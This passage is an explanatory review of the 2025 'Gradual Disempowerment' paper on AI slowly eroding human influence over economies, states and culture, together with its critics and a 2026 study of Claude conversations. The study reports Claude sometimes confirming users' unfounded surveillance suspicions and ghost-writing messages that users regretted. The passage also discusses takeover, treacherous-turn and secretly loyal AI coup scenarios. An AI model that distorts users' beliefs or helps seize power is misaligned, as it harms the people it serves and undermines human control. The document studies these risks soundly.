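Three months after Critch published his 50% estimate for slow extinction, six researchers gave this kind of risk its present name in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its lead authors were Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas. Kulveit had commented on Christiano's post in 2019. The other four were Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Krueger had co-written the 2020 report about human extinction with Critch.

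The slow path Critch described in 2024 relied on a minority of people who would accept the end of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues argued that humans could lose control without such a minority, and without AI systems that seek power. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function, and AI could remove that need.

### The argument in six claims

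1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep these systems in line with what people want. One is deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is the systems' need for human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
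4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift at once, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

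The third claim covers deliberate action too. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers' money matters to the company. People could keep every legal right they have today and still achieve less by using them.

A reader can accept the first five claims and reject the sixth. Institutions might drift for decades and still respond when conditions get bad enough. The loss of control would be permanent only if every attempt to correct the drift failed, and this part of the argument has the least evidence.

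The argument also depends on how AI develops. In the comments on Kulveit and colleagues' LessWrong post about the paper, one of the six authors summarized the argument as being about a long period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. During that period, civilization would serve people's interests more and more poorly, and this would be hard to resist. The same author said that a good objection would be that things are likely to move faster.

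### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment. Suppose a government wants to clear a town to build a dam. The residents can vote against it, which is an explicit form of control. But the government also needs clerks to send out the eviction notices and police officers to remove anyone who stays, and some of them have relatives in the town. If enough of them refuse, the eviction fails, even though no court or election has stopped it. If the clerks and police are automated, the residents can still vote, but the government no longer needs people who might refuse to carry out the eviction.

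Kulveit and colleagues add in the second claim that people find this support hard to recognize because they "have never seen its absence." Every state, company and religion has depended on human effort. People may therefore credit elections and markets for good results that came partly from this support.

This also makes the premise hard to test. Nobody can compare societies that need people with societies that don't, so the evidence has to come from partial cases. One commenter on the LessWrong post offered the counterexample that plenty of rich people, past and present, have done well without contributing work or ideas. This shows that a person can keep a lot of influence without being useful. But rich people rely on courts and police to protect their property, and other people staff both. It is still an open question whether property would protect its owners as well if hardly anyone's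 work mattered.

Another commenter thought people had been losing power to bureaucracies and corporations long before AI, and asked what made AI different. One reply was that an organization has always had to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run it, which gives those people at least a little bargaining power. One of the authors replied that a bureaucracy run by humans can take only actions that humans can think of and that its staff are willing to carry out, while an automated one would have neither limit.

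### Wages and what people can buy

In the economy, wages link people to production. Companies need workers and pay them, the workers spend the money, and other companies compete to make what the workers want. This works reasonably well even if nobody cares about human welfare.

If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies will pay less in wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then lose the main income they spend as consumers, unless governments redistributed money on an unprecedented scale. Companies would keep producing, but more of their output would go to other companies, governments and AI systems, and less to households. Households that own shares would still receive some income from them, and several critics of the paper rely heavily on this point.

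Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure to cut human involvement at every level, and they expect those who resist it to lose out to those who don't. A company that wanted to keep its human staff would therefore have trouble doing so. A commenter who defended this view on LessWrong made the idea precise with a small model. Teams A and B each consist of people and AI systems, and the people start out in charge. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing but requires that its people stay in charge. The more powerful team survives the week. The commenter predicted that A would survive, with people no longer in control of it.

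This model's conclusion depends mostly on the rule that only one team survives. Another participant asked why both couldn't survive, and suggested measuring how much power B loses each week and whether the loss continues. Losing 1% of its power once to keep people in charge would hardly hurt B, but losing 1% every week would reduce its power relative to A to about 59% of its starting level after a year and about 35% after two.

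### Taxes, soldiers and the example of oil

States depend on people for money and for force. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to want them educated, healthy and willing to pay, and the citizens can ask for something in return. Kulveit and colleagues compare what states might become under AI to rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or other natural resources. Such a government needs less from its people, so it has less reason to listen to them. Any government could be in this position if most of its tax revenue came from the profits of AI companies.

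Rulers also need people willing to put down protests, and regimes have fallen when soldiers and police refused. AI systems that carried out surveillance and policing would remove that risk.

The oil comparison is the best evidence in the paper, since it concerns real governments that became less dependent on their citizens' work. It probably understates the danger in one respect, because even the richest oil state still needs people in its army and ministries. But Norway, which earns a great deal from oil, was a stable democracy when it found the oil and remains one, which suggests that institutions built while a state needed its people can last after that need has weakened. Kulveit and colleagues describe a change that would happen to democracies and dictatorships alike, but the oil states give more reason to worry about the dictatorships.

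### Selection among ideas

The argument about culture draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how stories, customs and beliefs vary, spread and compete. So far they have all spread through people. An idea that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to run out of followers, so culture has had to stay compatible with human life. This protects people only weakly, since many harmful ideas have spread anyway.

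AI changes who makes culture and who passes it on. AI systems already write text, recommend videos and keep people company. As they do more of this, an idea's success depends more on whether AI systems produce and promote it, and less on whether it is good for the people who hold it. Suppose a companion app tries out thousands of personalities and keeps those that users find hardest to leave. One of these might encourage users to distrust their friends. A custom like that would soon cause problems in a village, where people need one another's help, but the app's users may rely on the app alone.

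The case about culture is the least developed of the three. One skeptical commenter accepted that AI could make better-tailored content and artificial friends, but didn't see how this would leave everyone completely fooled about the world. The argument doesn't strictly need that, because people who disagree about what is happening, or are merely distracted, would also find it hard to act together. But in that case culture only makes problems in the economy and the state harder to fix, and it would be odd to count it as a separate way of losing control.

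### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be richer and healthier than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet their own needs or protect themselves.

The two can be far apart. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people direct 70 of every 100 units of spending today and the economy then grows tenfold.

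| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spending that people direct | 70 | 140 | 7 |
| People's share | 70% | 14% | 0.7% |

In the middle column, people can buy twice as much as they do now if prices stay the same, but something other than their spending drives six-sevenths of the economy. In the last column, they can buy a tenth as much as they do now.

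A commenter on the LessWrong post used this kind of reasoning to correct the paper, pointing out that falling wages reduce what households can buy only if labor's share of income shrinks faster than total purchasing power grows. The commenter still thought the argument worked, because an economy responds to whoever has money, and people's share of the money would be falling either way. The situation in the middle column can also lead to the one in the last column. If automated companies bid against households for land and energy, both prices rise, and 140 units may buy less than 70 did.

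States can also fail their citizens to either degree. A government might pay everyone generously while ignoring what they think, or it might stop protecting them altogether.

Kulveit and colleagues write that a decent life for everyone takes substantial resources in global terms, so permanent disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes." In the LessWrong discussion, one participant put the cost of feeding everybody at around 1% of world output. Another replied that food is a low bar, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take something like all of today's output. They can both be right, because if the economy grew a hundredfold, today's standard of living for everyone would cost only about 1% of output. Critch had made a similar point to Christiano in 2021, arguing that the danger lay in the early years, before the economy had grown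 that much. Even after such growth, people would keep that standard of living only if whoever was in control was willing to pay for it.

Risk estimates depend heavily on whether they count relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe in itself. A reader who accepts their whole argument but counts only absolute disempowerment could reach a far lower estimate.

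### Why fixing one system may not help

Kulveit and colleagues use redistribution to explain why the three systems are hard to repair one at a time. If people lost their wages, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, and households could go on buying what they want. But this would move the burden from the economy to the state, because people's income would depend on the government choosing to pay it rather than on companies needing them.

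The government would have to be more reliable than before. But its revenue would come from a few AI companies, so it would have reason to keep them content, and its citizens would have no labor to withhold if it cut their payments. The companies could spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and people would get much of their news and advice from AI systems.

This doesn't prove that redistribution would fail. Many countries already pay pensions to tens of millions of people who no longer work, and these pensioners have political power. But pensioners have children who work, and workers expect to become pensioners. These ties would disappear if almost nobody worked.

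Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh before them, include only feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. As a result, he writes, they describe a society that slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition." In history, people have fought over new technologies, reinterpreted them and sometimes refused them. Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps well before it could replace most workers, and therefore thinks the gradual scenarios are unlikely to happen as written.

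The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and work together to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." They discuss people using the state and culture to defend their place in the economy, and argue that economic pressure in the other direction would be stronger. But they don't say how strong the resistance might be, and a probability estimate would have to account for that. Conflict would not necessarily make the future safer, either. A country bitterly divided over AI might restrict it or give more power to automated police.

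### Four kinds of response

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses into four groups, and the first is measurement. Researchers could track how much the economy, political decision-making and culture still depend on people, so that people would notice a decline while they could still act on it. Existing statistics are not much use for this. National accounts, for instance, divide income between labor and capital but do not show how much of the work AI has done.

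A second group of measures would limit AI's influence. Governments could require human decisions in critical matters, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax the revenue they generate. But a country that adopts these measures alone may fall behind countries that don't, just as a company that keeps its human staff may fall behind its competitors.

The third approach is to make people more effective. It includes faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with automated negotiations. These measures would ease the conflict between staying in control and staying competitive, because keeping people involved would reduce competitiveness less if they could make good decisions quickly.

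The last group is research on what Kulveit and colleagues call system-wide alignment, meaning how to keep a whole civilization of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. In the comments, one co-author gave an example of the problem. A government deploys an AI slightly more capable than people for internal use. Some officials want its governing document to prioritize world peace and others the nation, so the document becomes a muddle of both. Factions inside the government then compete to edit it. The system never arranges global cooperation and instead promotes the growth of one power structure, leaving everyone else permanently marginalized. The example involves no technical malfunction, and testing the system for obedience would not have revealed the problem.

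Kulveit and colleagues say these proposals fall short. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough. A participant in the LessWrong discussion had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, for details of how things might go well after AGI, and found that almost nobody had thought about it much. The closest thing to a plan was one researcher's checklist, which barely covered power, the state and what people would do. Duvenaud has since described gradual disempowerment as "much less shovel-ready" than work on the treacherous turn, meaning a funder would find fewer projects ready to start.

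The lack of a plan is a reason to do more research, but it is weak evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. People have dealt with some problems without a plan, and nobody had tried very hard to make one for this one.

### What came from Christiano and Critch

Most of the parts were already there in 2019 and 2021.

| | Christiano, 2019 | Critch, 2021 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
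| What pushes people out | AI systems that optimize proxies or seek influence | Competition among automated companies | Institutions that no longer need people |
| Must AI systems be misaligned with their owners? | Yes | Critch thought not; Christiano disagreed | No |
| Where it happens | Throughout society | Mainly in the economy | In the economy, states and culture |
| How it ends | Takeover, perhaps soon afterward | Extinction | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |

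The fourth claim, that AI will follow existing bad incentives more effectively, is close to Christiano's worry about proxies. The pressure on anyone who keeps people involved is the same as in Critch's production web. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge both men in the paper's related work section.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A commenter on LessWrong called this inaccurate, since *What failure looks like* includes a scenario in which people lose control suddenly. The commenter read Christiano as mostly arguing against the idea that AI would take its creators by surprise, without ruling out a sudden takeover by systems already known to be very powerful. The commenter is right, and Christiano's later remarks about a robot takeover within about a year further support this reading. The mistake could mislead readers who rely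 on Christiano's views to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment. The paper's description implies that he shifted probability from sudden takeover to a slow alternative, when he actually expected the slow process to lead to a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues leave out the influence-seeking AI in Part II of Christiano's story. In their version, humans can lose control even if the systems are obedient and nobody betrays anyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, takes seriously a scenario between the two, with an intermediate level of misalignment and no power-seeking. It compares this scenario to Christiano's Part I, but with perhaps somewhat better-aligned systems.

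The paper's main addition is implicit alignment, which gives a reason why the change would affect so many institutions at once. Critch had explained why a company would automate, but he had more trouble with Christiano's question of why an AI aligned with its shareholders would let them lose everything. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author gave a new answer in the comments, which was that companies, governments and other organizations build and run most AI, and that these organizations tend to preserve themselves. On this view, the AI in Christiano's question was aligned with the company rather than its shareholders. If AI systems serve organizations, and those organizations serve people much less well than they seem to, people can lose control even while every system does its job.

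Whether this removes misalignment from the story depends on whose wishes count. The AI system may be intent-aligned with an institution rather than a person. Christiano would probably say that a system that lets a company's human owners lose everything is misaligned with those owners, even if it follows the company's stated mission. The new answer does give a specific way for this to happen, which the production web stories lacked.

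In 2021 Shulman had expected governments to step in before competition between companies became fatal. Extending the argument to states and culture also casts doubt on that expectation, because governments are less likely to step in if they are losing their own reasons to serve people.

Finally, the paper gave the risk a short name, "gradual disempowerment." Before 2025, people discussing it had to refer to Part I of one blog post, a "production web," or a "whimper." A short phrase is easier to put in a survey, a funding call, or a list of risks. In a list next to AI takeover, it looks like a separate risk, whether or not it is one.

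### A "substantial risk" and no estimate

Kulveit and colleagues write that incremental progress in AI poses "a substantial risk of eventual human disempowerment," even without any coordinated power-seeking. They don't say how large a risk counts as substantial. A shorter version appeared at a machine learning conference in July 2025 under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its abstract gives no estimate either.

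They repeatedly contrast their scenario with an abrupt takeover, but the contrast is about how people lose control and does not imply that takeover is less likely than people had thought. At least one of the six, Duvenaud, did not regard the new risk as a replacement for the old one. He has said that the risk of a treacherous turn is still underfunded in absolute terms, and that gradual disempowerment may be "a subset or extension" of the alignment problem.

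The only risk estimate in the paper is Critch's "additional 50%" for slow extinction, from a 2024 post on AI healthtech. Critch was adding this to a 35% risk from an early loss of control, which Kulveit and colleagues leave out.

Critch's 50% is also not an estimate of the scenario in "Gradual Disempowerment", so someone convinced by the paper's argument about implicit alignment can't simply adopt his number. He counted only extinction, whereas "Gradual Disempowerment" also includes permanent disempowerment that leaves people alive. He based his estimate partly on people who would welcome or tolerate being replaced, and the paper's argument doesn't depend on such people.

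The speed of the process is also unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), took "gradual" to be relative to the standard takeover scenario and thought the process might take only a few years. A forecaster who sorts catastrophes by how long they last could therefore count the same future as either gradual disempowerment or a takeover, so it is clearer to sort them by whether AI systems seize power.

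Even then, gradual disempowerment and AI takeover may be connected. In the LessWrong discussion, one co-author admitted that the paper's account of how they relate "isn't very fleshed-out." This co-author was interested in the subject in good part because they thought gradual disempowerment makes takeover more likely, as races between developers do. People who depend on AI systems for their income, news and defense are in a poor position to stop those systems from seizing power.

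Suppose someone puts the risk of AI takeover at 10% and sees no other risk of people permanently losing control. After reading the paper, she thinks there is a 50% chance that society will become dependent on AI in the way it describes. In those futures, she puts the risk of takeover at 16% and the risk of people permanently losing control without a takeover at another 6%. Her overall risk of takeover is now 13% (5 points from the futures without dependence and 8 from those with it). Permanent loss of control without takeover adds 3 points, for a total of 16%. Gradual disempowerment, defined as a loss of influence without a seizure of power, accounts for only those 3 points, even though the argument for it raised her total by 6.

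## 2025 and 2026: objections to gradual disempowerment as a separate path

Many people who read the case for gradual disempowerment accepted parts of it but still thought the outcome unlikely. Some expected aligned AI, public resistance or a faster catastrophe to prevent it. Others thought the danger was real but expected it to leave a few people in charge, or to leave everyone too well off for the outcome to count as a catastrophe.

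These objections affect a risk estimate in different ways. Suppose a reader puts 20% on gradual disempowerment, 10% on sudden takeover and 70% on neither, for a total risk of 30%. Her total falls if she comes to believe that people would keep or recover their influence. It stays at 30% if she comes to believe that a different catastrophe would come first, because she then moves probability from gradual disempowerment to that catastrophe.

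### Honest advisers

In 2021 Christiano had argued that a company's aligned AI would warn the owners before they lost everything. Alignment researchers responded similarly to the 2025 paper. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) described hearing that the problem was not urgent, because either aligned AI systems would solve it later or humanity was doomed anyway.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post about the paper suggested that a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction, could act as an extension of its user. The commenter compared this to gaining prosthetic legs rather than being carried. If AI made people more capable in this way, institutions would have less reason to replace them. The commenter admitted that corrigibility was still a concept, far from a technical plan.

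Kulveit replied by asking how everyone would get such an adviser. He argued that companies and governments shape what the most capable systems are aligned to, and that by the time anyone builds an AI capable of solving the problem, weaker AI will already have made people less important to these institutions. For each person to have a faithful representative, individuals would first have to gain a lot of power that bureaucracies, states and corporations now hold. Mowshowitz went further and called gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users, provided nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. Duvenaud made much the same argument in an interview that Robert Wiblin summarized, predicting that people would go from being essential producers to "meddlesome parasites" in an economy led by machines.

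Kulveit gives a good reason to doubt that everyone will have a loyal AI adviser. But people could learn a lot from an AI that a company built for its own purposes, as long as it honestly answered their questions about where things were heading. A bigger difficulty is that a warning doesn't give people the power to act on it. Someone who learns that her employer and government no longer need her still has to find a way to make them listen.

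The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns leaders. Shulman's 2021 argument needed only a handful of governments to get honest advice and agree to slow down, which they have the power to do. But they would also have to care about keeping their citizens influential, and a leader might be more interested in advice on staying in office.

Suppose the reader thinks that people or their leaders would have honest advisers in half of the futures she had assigned to gradual disempowerment, and that the advice would lead them to stop the process in 60% of that half. People keep control in those futures, so she subtracts 6 of the 20 percentage points she had given the slow path. That path falls to 14% and her total to 24%.

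### Superintelligence arriving first

Some researchers don't expect there to be enough time for gradual disempowerment. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the speed of AI progress with Christiano in 2021. Yudkowsky said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Until then, companies would still need workers and states would still need taxpayers.

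Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains that the slower the change someone expects, the more sense it makes to build up the ability to steer governments and companies, and the less depends on getting every technical detail right in advance. Yudkowsky objected that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look smooth at the time.

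*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, also leaves little time for a slow loss of human control. In it, AI takes over most of the work of AI research within a year. Jedlička counts the scenario among conventional accounts, in which AI systems seize control rapidly.

Kulveit conceded that the risk of a sudden jump in capabilities is "real and unacceptably high" and that gradual disempowerment matters most if people don't rapidly lose control first.

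The objection holds only if the superintelligence takes over. If it arrives early and does what its owners want, companies and states can replace people even faster than before. Mowshowitz's baseline includes this case. Expecting superintelligence soon is therefore not enough to rule out gradual disempowerment, because the outcome also depends on whether the superintelligence obeys its owners.

If she decides that in half of her slow futures a misaligned system would seize power before the slow process was complete, her estimate for gradual disempowerment falls from 20% to 10% and her estimate for takeover rises from 10% to 20%. The objection gives her reason to doubt the slow path, but her total risk stays at 30%.

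Gradual disempowerment can also make a sudden seizure of power more likely. Kulveit wrote that it increases the risk of coups, and a reader asked whether he meant coups by people using AI, by misaligned AI, or both. A coup by AI would count as sudden takeover, while a coup by people belongs with the worry that a small group will use AI to rule.

### Whether societies would resist

Jedlička's complaint that the gradual scenarios leave out opposition rests on a broader criticism, that they treat technology as what drives history and people as onlookers. He thinks a society's response to AI depends on what people believe about AI as well as on what AI does. A bank can fail because customers wrongly believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, people might organize against AI because they expect it to replace them, long before it can.

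Jedlička calls the extreme case a social singularity, an abrupt change in how society behaves, caused by the expectation of a technological singularity and strong enough to redirect the development of AI. It could slow or stop that development, so predicting that AI will displace everyone might prevent it from happening.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than his argument. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects of such resistance often didn't last. He thinks today's workers may do better because many of the jobs at risk belong to skilled professionals who can organize. He points to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, and to hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. He also expects some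 people to side with AI, including those whose jobs depend on the industry or who are attached to AI companions.

The screenwriters could strike because studios needed scripts. A commenter on Kulveit's essay contrasted this with Belarus, where people protested after Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won an election. The protests didn't sway the rulers, which the commenter attributed to the protesters' lack of bargaining power. The timing of resistance therefore matters, because people who wait until they feel the loss may have no bargaining power left. Jedlička expects serious conflict earlier, before AI has replaced most workers, when a strike could still be effective.

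Jedlička also doubts that every region would follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence, which would require every major region to follow that path. If three regions each had an independent 50% chance of disempowering their people, the chance of all three doing so would be 12.5%. But the regions compete, and if the one that automates fastest forces the others to follow, the chance is closer to 50%. Jedlička shows that regions differ but doesn't show that a region could stay different under this pressure.

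Sahoo (2026) replies with a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In it, institutions pay attention to visible crises and neglect slow problems, which wears down people's capacity to govern. Once that capacity falls below a threshold, they lack the resources to rebuild it. Without safeguards, this happens in 15 to 20 years in the simulation. Combining ways to contest AI decisions with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems delays it until year 25 to 35 but doesn't prevent it.

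This is weak evidence because Sahoo assumes both the decline and the threshold, so the simulation mostly shows what follows if they exist. It also tests official procedures, not the strikes, parties and revolts that Jedlička has in mind. And a delay may help more than Sahoo allows. If people had a 3% chance each year of finding a lasting solution, the chance of still having none would be about 60% after 17 years and 40% after 30. Reducing the reader's 20% by the same third would bring the slow path down to about 13% and her total to about 23%.

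A forecaster who lowers her estimate of gradual disempowerment because of Jedlička's argument might have to move some of that probability to other catastrophes. He expects confrontations within and between countries, some of them violent, and a war over AI could itself be disastrous. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment much as the gradual scenarios describe. He gives no probabilities, so his paper supports lowering an estimate but doesn't indicate by how much.

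### The problem of passing the burden along

Kulveit noticed that people who expect society to cope often count on a particular institution, but rarely the one under discussion. When he described how AI could reduce people's economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute wealth. When he explained why the state might stop caring about its citizens, they turned to democracy and culture, and when he raised doubts about culture, they went back to economics or government. He called this a shell game, after the trick in which the pea is always under another cup. He found it especially common among people who worked on one of these areas and knew the others less well.

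Kulveit also described a "flinch," in which someone follows the argument and then turns to a more familiar risk or a technical detail, such as whether machines could ever give massages. He suspected that money, careers and professional networks made it hard for people to think about the argument. He presented this as his own impression and ended by saying he didn't know what was really going on.

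Several commenters thought the explanation was simpler. One read the summary, quickly judged the scenario unlikely and stopped. This reader expected power to be more concentrated, AI to improve faster and alignment to be hard for any goal, and doubted that society would keep its present shape for long enough. Another commenter said the paper was still not easy after 20 to 30 minutes, even for someone who knew the authors and the related work.

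The shell game is a fair criticism of anyone who names a rescuer without checking whether AI would weaken it too, but it doesn't prove that every rescuer would fail. A third commenter wanted people to settle this by working through detailed examples, such as what a particular state might look like in five years. Another had tried to write such a story and put the chance of anything even roughly like it at 0.1%. Any story with enough detail is unlikely, and a thousand different stories could each have the same chance, so that figure isn't an estimate of the whole risk. Still, without such examples it is hard to tell whether the loss of control depends on one failure or several.

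### A few people ruling with AI

One critic in the same discussion thought gradual disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe in most worlds where AI obeys its users, because a few people with greatly enhanced abilities would still decide much of what happened. The critic saw no reason for these people to give AI systems strong property rights, since that would make AI more expensive to use. Companies with no human staff might exist, but humans would own what they produced.

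In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues described how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, for example by building systems that were secretly loyal to the group. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that once AI can do ordinary people's work, there is less incentive to invest in those people. They called this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil-rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues described a very similar mechanism and also used the oil comparison.

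The disagreement is mostly about who is left in charge. If a ruler no longer needs soldiers, officials or taxpayers and governs forever, nearly everyone has lost their influence, but the ruler, who is human, has kept it. This outcome is not gradual disempowerment if the term means a loss of human influence to AI.

One commenter doubted that the few would remain in control of themselves. The commenter argued that people who win a hard competition often forget why they wanted to win, and that a sudden gain in power would make this worse. The commenter imagined a future filled with worker AIs, a handful of people who are high all the time, and one superintelligent human whose obsession with growth has replaced nearly every other desire. The critic answered that very rich people care more about status than growth and would probably live in luxury with servants, but offered "no guarantees" that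 anyone else would survive.

Neither of them had evidence about how such rulers would behave. Still, the exchange shows that the objection does little to lower the total risk. If the reader thinks a few people would keep real control in half of her slow futures, she should move 10 points from gradual disempowerment to permanent rule by a small group. Her total remains 30% as long as she counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. The move does change which work would reduce the risk, because limits on who may command powerful AI would help against a coup but might do little about competition that no one controls.

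### Rich and powerless

People who expect the same future can disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe. A commenter on Kulveit's essay gave the example of humans living as happy pets, which some would consider fine and others very bad. This disagreement arises mainly over relative disempowerment.

Much depends on whether people would stay comfortable after losing the power to demand it. One commenter asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replied that people who work care about those who don't, because many are family, but that societies have also killed or sterilized people they considered a burden, often when resources were not scarce. The first commenter saw precedents in both directions and noted that AI systems lack the biological drive to care for humans but have learned from far more human writing than any person has read. They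 expected a fully disempowered humanity to become mostly irrelevant within decades or, more likely, centuries.

Suppose 15 of the reader's 20 points cover futures in which people stay rich and safe, and the other 5 cover futures in which they eventually lose their wealth and safety too. If she refuses to count comfortable powerlessness as a catastrophe, gradual disempowerment adds only 5 points and her total falls from 30% to 15%. She still expects the same futures, but someone comparing the two estimates could easily conclude that she had become more optimistic.

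She might also count only part of the 15 points, reasoning that a rich but powerless humanity has lost only some of what the future could have held. That would be a sensible way to compare outcomes, but it would give an expected loss, like Christiano's 10% in 2019, rather than a probability.

### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Most of this debate has relied on history and imagination. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in how people already use AI, analyzing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had helped write the 2025 paper.

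The researchers measured what they call situational disempowerment, which has three forms. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs about reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't share that priority. Or it might write a public comment for her that fails to express her view. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for these distortions, not whether they had happened.

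One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe." More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
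| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential for any distortion, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

In some conversations, Claude told people that their suspicions of being watched were "CONFIRMED." In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent messages Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." The researchers found no signs that anyone had adopted a value judgment that was not their own, but people may not notice such a change or may never come back to mention it.

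At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day. The rates come from one company's product, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a person later changed her mind.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly from around June 2025. It also rose within sensitive subjects, so people discussing those subjects more often can't fully explain the increase. The researchers couldn't determine the cause. Newer models may have behaved differently, people may have become more willing to confide in an AI, or different people may have started submitting ratings.

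Situational disempowerment differs from gradual disempowerment in kind as well as scale. A translator who loses her job to AI, understands why, and spends her time on things she cares about is not disempowered in this study's sense, even though she has lost some influence over the economy. Someone else might believe everything a chatbot says and still hold a powerful job. Sharma and colleagues describe the 2025 scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that fits human values less well. The study doesn't test whether this happens.

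The study is more relevant to whether AI advisers would be honest. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and most of those who seemed to have adopted a false belief went on believing it. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Although Anthropic had trained this model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering. An assistant that learns from people's approval may therefore be slow to tell them things they don't want to hear. This is a modest reason to be less confident in AI advisers, though better training could remove it.

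### The falling share of pay

Economic statistics come closer to measuring what Kulveit and colleagues were worried about. Pay and benefits for American employees make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, down from a peak around 1970.

Kulveit and colleagues gave labor's share as about 60%, but that figure comes from a different series, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that labor's share fell. The lower figure covers only what employees receive. Broader measures are higher because they also include part of what self-employed people earn. Measuring a trend requires following the same series over time.

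The decline is in the direction the theory predicts, but it began decades before companies could use AI to replace many workers. The other half of the income includes profits, rent, the earnings of the self-employed, taxes and an allowance for equipment wearing out. It has not gone to AI, and much of it still goes to people, though very unequally, who can spend it and vote on how to tax it. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions or a few very profitable companies.

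A low labor share also doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Governments can raise wages or tax profits, and workers can still bargain with employers who need them. The share would be stronger evidence of gradual disempowerment if it kept falling as AI did more of the work, and if serious attempts to reverse the fall kept failing.

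## How beliefs should change when a new possibility is noticed

Anyone who adds gradual disempowerment to the futures they consider has to change their other probabilities too, because all the probabilities must add up to 100%. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for starting to consider a new possibility. The standard theory of how to revise beliefs has no rule for it.

### Why ordinary updating gives no answer

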